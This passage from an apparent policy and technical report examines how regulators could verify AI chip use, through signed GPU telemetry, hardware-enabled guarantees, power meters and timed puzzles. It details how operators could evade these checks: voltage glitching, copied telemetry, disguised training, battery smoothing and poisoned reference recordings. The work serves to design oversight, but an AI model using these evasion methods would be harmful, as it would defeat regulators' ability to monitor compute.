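A rule also has to specify what happens after a gap. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips in tamper-detecting cases could send frequent "all OK" signals, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. They also describe firmware that stops the chip unless a regulator regularly renews its licence. If the regulator renewed only after receiving complete records, an operator who withheld them would lose the use of the chip. This would enforce completeness much better than an investigation, but it would give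 the regulator a remote off switch.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report only some of the chips in a training run. They discuss encrypting the traffic between chips so that each chip could identify the others it was working with. A declared chip's record could then list those chips, which would expose any undeclared ones. A cluster made up entirely of undeclared chips would still go undetected, so a regulator would also need chip registries and inspections.

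### What each hardware proposal adds

Four proposals would supply different parts of this record. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and the chip had a current licence where the rules required one. For telemetry, the main benefit is that an operator could not use the chip without the approved reporting firmware.

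According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues proposes building on counters that chips already have. The paper notes that the H100 tracks arithmetic operations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic, and proposes extra logic to compare such counts with a licensed maximum. When the licence ran out, the GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest way to meter computing but also the weakest against a cheater, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

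The proposal by O'Gara and colleagues comes closest to the signed record. Meters would pass measurements to a secure part of the chip, which would sign them with a key that never leaves the device. They suggest that meters and a small signing module might be enough without a full secure enclave, whose extra encryption could slow AI work.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, flexHEG, which puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in one tamper-proof case. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data and instructions that pass through as well as the counters. Opening the case wipes the signing key, so an operator who broke in could no longer sign false records. Soldering extra resistors onto the board would also require opening the case.

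FlexHEG also has the highest costs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. They guess that developers would accept 1–2% in extra costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% to satisfy regulations. The case must also let out the GPU's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a B200.

| Proposal | What it adds to the record | Would it work on chips already sold? | Time |
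|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Assurance that the chip runs approved firmware | An early version, through a firmware update | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| RAND (Kulp and colleagues) | Counts of operations and data transfers, with limits | The counters exist, but the limits need extra logic | Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Meters that users cannot reset, and signatures | Perhaps in part, through firmware | Several years if the chip's design has to change |
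| Petrie and colleagues | Independent checks and protection against physical tampering | Possibly, by adding or replacing a component | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new chips |

### Existing chips and new ones

A firmware update would be the quickest way to get signed readings. The GPU System Processor already has access to the whole GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne, and NVIDIA's attestation report has a free-form field with room for 28 seconds of the nine readings. However, NVIDIA would have to write and sign the update, and existing chips might lack suitable storage for a counter that survives restarts. The regulator could partly make up for the missing counter by treating each restart as the beginning of a new chain, but would lose the energy total for the time between chains.

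Firmware is also open to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply just as secure boot checks a signature. On an unprotected chip, unsigned firmware can then pass the check. An operator could try this on its own GPUs in private, as often as it liked.

Adding a component to a finished server reduces the dependence on NVIDIA. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing either the network card, which handles traffic between servers, or the plug-in module that manages the server. The management module would be easier to swap and already receives power figures, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A flexHEG prototype that relies on high-resolution power measurements already exists.

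New chips would offer the best protection but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's range covers only development, and Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would then need four more years to spread widely enough.

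### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. At some plants it relies on instruments that the operator owns or shares, so it has to establish that the data are authentic. Inspectors can test the instrument with reference material they bring, seal its cabinet, and have electronics beside the detector sign the data before the data reach the operator's computers.

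Each step has a GPU equivalent. Readings would be signed on the chip instead of beside the detector, and the server would be sealed instead of the cabinet. Instead of measuring reference material, an inspector could run a standard program whose power draw on that GPU model is well known. A card with doubled-up resistors would report about half the expected power.

The IAEA also compares the nuclear material a plant should hold with what inspectors find, and judges the difference against a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A regulator could do the same with chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. If 1% of the time on 100,000 declared GPUs went unexplained, an operator would need more than three years to hide a run of that size. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations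 to identify models that pose systemic risk, and a run of that size could be hidden in about 116 days. A regulator enforcing the lower threshold would therefore have to accept less unexplained time or demand explanations sooner.

Ansari concludes that AI verification should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Petrie and Aarne agree for rules that only require verification. They acknowledge that skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips undetected. This standard only works if inspectors can visit. Otherwise, the hardware has to respond to tampering by itself, for example by wiping its key.

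The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for undeclared sites. Environmental samples can reveal traces of nuclear material that a state never declared, but a hidden GPU leaves no chemical trace. Its heat output and electricity use can also resemble those of other computers.

### Trust in the manufacturer

Relying on even a perfect record means trusting the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. NVIDIA says that it destroys its copies of each GPU's private key, and a verifier has to take its word for this. O'Gara and colleagues prefer chips that generate their own keys, so that no outside copy ever exists.

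A small guarantee processor would be easier to check than a whole GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that one compromised supplier could not falsify a record. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available ways to protect chips from tampering during design and manufacture, found that no single one was sufficient, and recommended using several layers.

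### Back doors and privacy

Many people will suspect that a reporting function is a back door. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that government agencies could access encrypted voice messages. Objections about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use.

Signed telemetry requires far less power over the chip than Clipper had over phone calls, because it only reports readings and the operator can see each record before sending it. Most of the hardware proposals also add a way to disable chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of security blocks in future AI chips, each checking for permission to run. Ansari estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take less than 1% of an H100's transistors, so the main obstacle is political. An operator or government might accept signed readings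 but refuse an off switch, so a regulator that wants the readings soon has good reason to keep them separate. Petrie and colleagues would likewise isolate flexHEG's tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The readings can be sensitive. A second-by-second log of a whole fleet would show a competitor when a developer started a large run, how long it lasted and how often it failed. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of leaks, could push developers to race harder. FlexHEG would let chips combine their results into one claim, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure.

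A simpler system could leave the readings with the operator and send the regulator only their hash each minute, along with the other fields. For 100,000 GPUs, this would cut daily traffic from 349 to about 45 gigabytes. Inspectors would ask for the full readings from a few random hours and use the hashes to check whether the operator had changed them. The regulator would not need the other readings to search for copied records, because the nonces and signatures already rule out replays.

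### Chips that only one side can inspect

The hardest case is a treaty between states that make their own chips. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a signature from a Huawei GPU, and Chinese inspectors could not rule out that NVIDIA had supplied American data centres with special chips that sign false readings. Each side could check the other's signatures, but a valid signature would not show that the readings were accurate.

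Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see flexHEG's most distinctive advantages in agreements between states. If the guarantee processor controls all data entering and leaving the AI chip, it can treat the chip as a black box. The two sides would then need to agree on one small, open design instead of on each other's GPUs.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a similar plan. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them to each other. According to the report, this could make rules on AI development in data centres verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

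## Can outside measurements check the counters?

Signed telemetry needs new firmware or new chips, and a manufacturer that both sides trust. A verifier can instead try to check existing counters from outside, either by measuring a GPU's electricity use with the verifier's own instrument or by giving the GPU a task and timing the answer. Neither method relies on what the host reports, but both need the operator's cooperation, such as access to the building or a share of each chip's time.

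### Comparing the counters with a meter

Suppose the host of an eight-GPU server reports that each GPU is drawing 250 watts, when all eight are training and drawing 650 watts each. A meter on the GPUs' power supply would read about 5.2 kilowatts, 3.2 more than the reported total of 2. A 5% error in the meter would account for 260 watts of that gap, and a 5% error in the GPUs' sensors for another 100. The gap is about nine times the sum of those errors, so measurement error cannot explain it.

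The server's main cable is easier to reach than the GPUs' own supply, but it also feeds everything else in the case. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, researchers connected a calibrated laboratory meter to a server with four H100s and subtracted the power that the GPUs, main processors and memory reported. The remainder was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts during a stress test of the processors and memory. A verifier who had measured this remainder beforehand would need to allow for about 160 watts of variation. The host also reports the processors' power, so an operator could attribute any excess power to busy processors, but a server's two main processors use at most a few hundred watts each.

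Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Some GPUs measure their power for only part of each tenth of a second, so a verifier should compare energy totals over several minutes rather than single readings. Logging software can also cause gaps. In the same study, a script queried nvidia-smi for power ten times a second while the GPU trained image-recognition models. In 39% of the epochs (passes through the training data), it collected ten readings or fewer over an average of 11.8 seconds and underreported the power. Its energy figures for single epochs correlated at only 0.64 with the meter's, compared with 0.99 when the researchers called NVML directly. These errors occurred without any cheating, so a mismatch of this kind is a reason to inspect the site but doesn't prove forgery.

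The verifier also has to measure all the power that reaches the card. Plug-in GPUs take up to 75 watts through the PCIe slot and the rest through cables. Yang and colleagues needed an extra circuit board to measure the slot's share, and could still miss up to 10 watts.

### Which false records would still pass?

An energy comparison tests only the power reading, which leaves an operator several ways to pass it.

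| What the operator reports while a GPU trains | Would an energy comparison expose it? |
|---|---|
| A recording of lighter work | Yes, because the meter shows more power than the record |
| A recording of inference with the same average power | Not from the daily total, though a second-by-second comparison probably would |
| The true power, with the other eight readings copied from a recording | No |
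| Another GPU's readings, swapped with its own, when one meter covers both | No, because the total stays the same |
| Genuine readings from a disguised job | No, because nothing in the record is false |
| Nothing, because the GPU is undeclared but shares the meter | Yes, because no record explains its power |

Copying only eight of the readings creates the most difficult case for a verifier. The host has the true wattage, so it can report that live and copy utilisation, memory use and PCIe traffic from Monday's inference. A classifier might detect that power and memory activity no longer rise and fall together, but the operator could search its recordings for a stretch that matches the live wattage.

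The verifier can avoid this problem by ignoring the other eight readings and working out the type of job from the meter's own record. Several studies in autumn 2026 tested whether that is possible.

### A clamp on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp wrapped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that responds to changes in current, around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the signal 10 million times a second in five-second traces. Their 930 genuine traces cover 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A two-stage random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%.

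Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that adjusts the model's weights. The speed of the GPU's memory limits this step, so the current briefly drops. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was cut by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, so a real system could use much cheaper recorders.

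They then recorded 680 traces of training in disguise. The table shows the share that the classifier recognised as training.

| Disguise | Classifier trained only on genuine traces | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimiser update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the job down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
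| Training a small add-on, mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

In the hardest disguise, the optimiser update takes up only about 1% of the recording, too little to change the averages that the classifier uses. The added rule looks for the update directly. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

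and relabels a trace as training if the dip is deep enough and most of its signal lies below 10,000 cycles a second, which separates an update from an idle moment. Typical dips in the disguised jobs had a depth of about 0.68, against a threshold of 0.32. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule relabelled no genuine inference or non-AI trace, which guarantees a clean result on those traces but not on new ones. They did not test an operator who knew the rule and tried to fill in the dip.

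Their inference traces cover only the phase in which a model reads a prompt, not when it writes an answer. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of their classifier on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises labelled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The version trained only on genuine traces made that mistake 2.4% of the time, but missed a training job that shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson's equipment and model differed from theirs, which may explain part of the failure. A regulator would face the same differences between its laboratory and an operator's site.

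The coil also cannot be used for the energy comparison, because it does not respond to steady current. A GPU drawing a constant 250 watts and one drawing a constant 650 watts would look the same. An audit of NVML needs a sensor that measures steady current, such as the shunt resistors that Yang and colleagues used, or a Hall-effect clamp, which is easier to fit but less accurate.

### One meter for the whole building

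A large data centre would need thousands of clamps. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether one meter on the building's supply could replace them. When many GPUs train a model together, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests arrive at random.

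The beat drifts, since one slow GPU delays all the others, so a search for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a drifting signal. It divides five minutes of power readings into *N* overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how strongly each frequency *k* stands out in each frame *j*, a quantity they call *L*. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

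*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

A path gains points for passing through strong frequencies and loses a point for each 1/16 of a cycle per second that it moves between frames. A drifting beat scores higher than random fluctuations because a gradually changing path can follow the beat but not the fluctuations.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 1% of windows without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because they smooth out a beat that lasts about a second. The H100's default power reading is a one-second average, so even an untampered power log from NVML would work poorly with this method.

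Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the beat from an inspector whose method the operator knows. Random pauses hid at most 24% of windows and made training take 2.6 times as long. The only effective approach was to vary the work in each cycle enormously. The strongest version hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from each calculation. In a test with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

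A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the researchers also combined windows. If *p* is the chance that an innocent window would score at least as high as the one observed, the window contributes a factor of 1/(2√*p*), and the test raises an alarm when the product of these factors passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough. After a day, the test had flagged 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise, and it had wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 innocent days. For 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up, so watching longer would not have helped. The calculation assumes that innocent windows are independent, which may not be true at a real site with a fixed routine.

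The detection and false-alarm rates all come from simulated power, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. The researchers did time the random pauses on a real A100. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference part themselves and could not check it against real data. They note that other regular activity could also trigger the method, such as servers that only read prompts, large batches of evaluations, and the A100's own power controller, which produces a beat of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second.

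An operator could also install a battery that charges and discharges in time with the beat, so that the building's demand looks flat. Data centres may want such equipment anyway, to protect the electricity grid from swings in demand. The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, since its charging and discharging would follow the beat.

### Flagging anything undeclared

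Kimpson's November study tests a way to detect hidden training without knowing what it looks like. The operator declares every kind of work a GPU does, the verifier records the current during each, and a monitor flags anything different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and gave an algorithm recordings of only three permitted activities: reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The algorithm flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training disguised in five ways.

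To test it as a continuous monitor, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting 5 to 240 seconds, among periods of inference. The monitor detected every one, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is still uncertain.

The recordings that define permitted work are the weak point, because the operator runs the GPU while the verifier makes them. The monitor flags a window if its score is above a threshold, and Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of a separate set of permitted recordings would exceed it. If training makes up 5% of that set, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 genuine ones, or 90 seconds in about half an hour of recording, reduced detection of the best-hidden job from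 100% to zero. The monitor then raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier had no sign that anything was wrong.

A careless verifier can cause the same failure. When Kimpson included idle periods in the threshold set but left them out of the recordings the algorithm learned from, the monitor missed all 188 bursts. A test with ordinary training exposed the mistake, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of those windows. The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of cheating, because the altered monitor still detected plain training but missed the better-hidden job. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and use test jobs that closely resemble permitted work. They would also have to record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from one session flagged 29% of ordinary answer writing on other days.

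The study used one small model, with 168 million weights, and three permitted activities. A commercial provider runs many models under changing demand, and each one would need its own recordings. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared scientific calculations. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

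### How much work can a power meter miss?

A rule that sets a limit on operations needs a number, and energy seems a natural way to estimate it, since every operation costs some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfectly accurate meter would still allow. The total energy is

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

where *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ their average energy costs, and *E*₀ everything else the GPU consumes. The verifier measures only *E*.

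The cost of an operation varies a great deal. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. The operator can therefore run its declared work with cheap numbers, let the verifier assume that the numbers were expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most that the energy total allows is

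*C*₂ ≤ [ (*r*₁,high − *r*₁,low) × *C*₁ + Δ*E*₀ ] / *r*₂,low

where Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty in the other consumption. Power that does not go into calculation varied over a range of about 41 watts, and the cheapest hidden operation, an 8-bit multiplication by zeros, cost 0.51 picojoules. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the machine, and hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most 16-bit work the A100 can do in the same period. Uncertainty about how much the declared work consumes accounts for 0.90 of this, and uncertainty about other consumption accounts for 0.26. The ratio can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

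A real operator may not achieve every part of the worst case at once, so the researchers also built an attack. They ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work making up the difference. The cheating runs hid up to 41% of the machine's capacity and still passed. NVML would have reported the power of these runs accurately, so auditing it would have found nothing wrong.

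More information lowers the limit, as this table shows. Each row adds to the one above.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a share of the A100's capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy total, and that the declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from running it again on the verifier's own hardware under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| That the hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model calculation they measured | 0.071 |
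| That the GPU was busy throughout, so it never fell to its lowest idle power | 0.059 |

The step to 0.34 depends on knowing the GPU's clock speed, and no method of observing that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The last two rows rest on assumptions about the hidden job that the verifier cannot check. The measurements come from one type of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from NVML's counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. An external meter would add its own error. Kimpson and colleagues also leave open how to extend the formula from one GPU to a building. For now, a verifier with a power meter can show that a reported wattage is false much more reliably than that an operator stayed below 10^26 operations.

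### Timing the GPU's answers

A GPU that is busy with one job has less capacity for another. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared and colleagues, proposes four kinds of puzzle based on this fact. Each puzzle is built on a fresh random number, and a verifier would send it over a network.

In the hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. It can only guess and check, so the time to find an answer varies widely even on an idle chip. If the GPU tries *R* inputs a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

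P(time > *t*) = e^(−*Rpt*)

and about 14% of answers take more than twice the average time through bad luck alone. The verifier therefore has to add up the times of many puzzles. The researchers recommend at least 20. With 20 puzzles and a 5% false-alarm rate, a GPU that another job had slowed to half speed would fail their test about 93% of the time.

The delay function has much steadier timing. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times in a row, modulo a large number *N*:

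*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra hardware does not shorten the chain. Anyone who knew the two prime factors of *N* could take a shortcut, so they must stay secret. The GPU returns a short proof with the answer, and the verifier can check it without repeating the squarings.

Matrix puzzles use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI. The researchers had an H100 multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. To check a product *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most 1 time in 32. The five checks take roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices again. But the answer contains about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, so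 a distant verifier could wait longer for the transfer than for the calculation. A small computer in the data centre would avoid the delay but would need protection from the operator.

In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe. On an H100, the fetch added more than 350 milliseconds, and response times with and without it did not overlap in 550 measurements. A large language model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the data, and the answers slowed visibly.

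### What does a slow answer reveal?

A slow answer to a puzzle can contradict a counter. If a log reports 3% utilisation but puzzles take twice as long as on an idle chip of the same model, the GPU is probably doing work that the log omits. If the log shows a small model in memory but the 60-gigabyte block keeps being moved out, the memory figure is doubtful.

A slow answer does not show what the other job is. Monfared and colleagues ran language models in the background and found that delays grew with model size, but these background jobs were all inference, so their results do not show that timings can distinguish inference from training. A slow network or a scheduling conflict could also delay an answer.

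An operator can also evade occasional puzzles by pausing a hidden training job while the GPU solves each one. The memory test is harder to evade because the operator has to reload 60 gigabytes onto the GPU in time to answer. Sending puzzles continuously would leave no gaps for hidden training, but it would use more of the GPU's resources. In ten-minute tests alongside inference, continuous hash, delay and matrix puzzles used noticeable amounts of power and memory, and the hash and delay puzzles clearly slowed the language model. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupied three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which few operators would accept permanently on chips they bought to run large models.

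The researchers say their measurements are "not designed to deliver cryptographic proof of correct execution". A correct answer shows that some machine did the work, but not which one. They propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer, but this would not distinguish one H100 from another, and they accept that an operator could pass a puzzle to an identical chip. They also set no formal thresholds and did not measure the rates of false alarms or missed detections. Without those rates, a regulator cannot calculate how much a late answer should change its view, though it can do this for a classifier's report.

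### Choosing between meters and puzzles

| | Clamp on each GPU | Meter on the building | Timed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Inside every server, probably with inspectors on site | The electricity supply and any batteries | A network connection and a program on each host |
| Main cost | A sensor and recorder for each GPU | A few meters | GPU time, power or memory |
| Privacy | Fast recordings may reveal details of the model | Shows when large jobs run | Response times show roughly how busy the GPU is |
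| Scale tested | One H200 | Simulated data centres | Two GPU models, one chip at a time |
| What the verifier must trust | The clamp and its recorder | The meter, and the list of cables into the building | The expected times for an honest chip, and the clock that measures the replies |

The cost of clamps depends mostly on how many GPUs need one. Rahman's project budget on Manifund lists Hall-effect sensors at $5 each and a Rogowski coil at $150. At $150 each, coils for 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million, not counting recorders and installation.

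Storing the data could be a bigger problem. At two bytes per sample, sampling 10 million times a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day for each GPU, and sampling 38,000 times a second produces about 6.6 gigabytes. The nine NVML readings take up 3 megabytes. A verifier would probably classify the signal on site and keep only short samples. This would also ease the privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from similar signals. Two readings a second from a building's meter reveal much less.

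Puzzles are the only option in the table that needs no physical access, so they suit a verifier who cannot visit. A cloud company checking its own tenants has little use for puzzles because it can read the counters directly. Clamps and meters suit a regulator or treaty partner with the right to enter the building. States would probably accept a single building meter more readily than an instrument inside every server.

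### The meter needs protection too

The operator controls the room where the meter sits, so it could try to falsify the meter's readings instead of the GPU's. It could move a clamp to another cable, feed the recorder an artificial signal, or power some of the GPUs through a cable that bypasses the meter. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their probe would need its own tamper-resistant mechanisms. Both studies by Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the operator cannot forge the meter's readings.

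A meter is much easier to protect than a GPU. The verifier can choose its design and manufacturer, and two states could build one together. The meter can have its own signing key and include the verifier's nonce with each batch of readings, which no NVIDIA chip yet does for telemetry. Seals would show whether anyone had opened it. Inspectors would have to trace every supply line to find bypass cables, and return to check for new ones.

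Meters and puzzles could also support each other. If the verifier sends a matrix puzzle to a GPU with a clamp on its cables, the clamp should record a burst of activity at the same moment. An answer that arrives on time without a burst probably came from another chip. None of these studies tested the combination.
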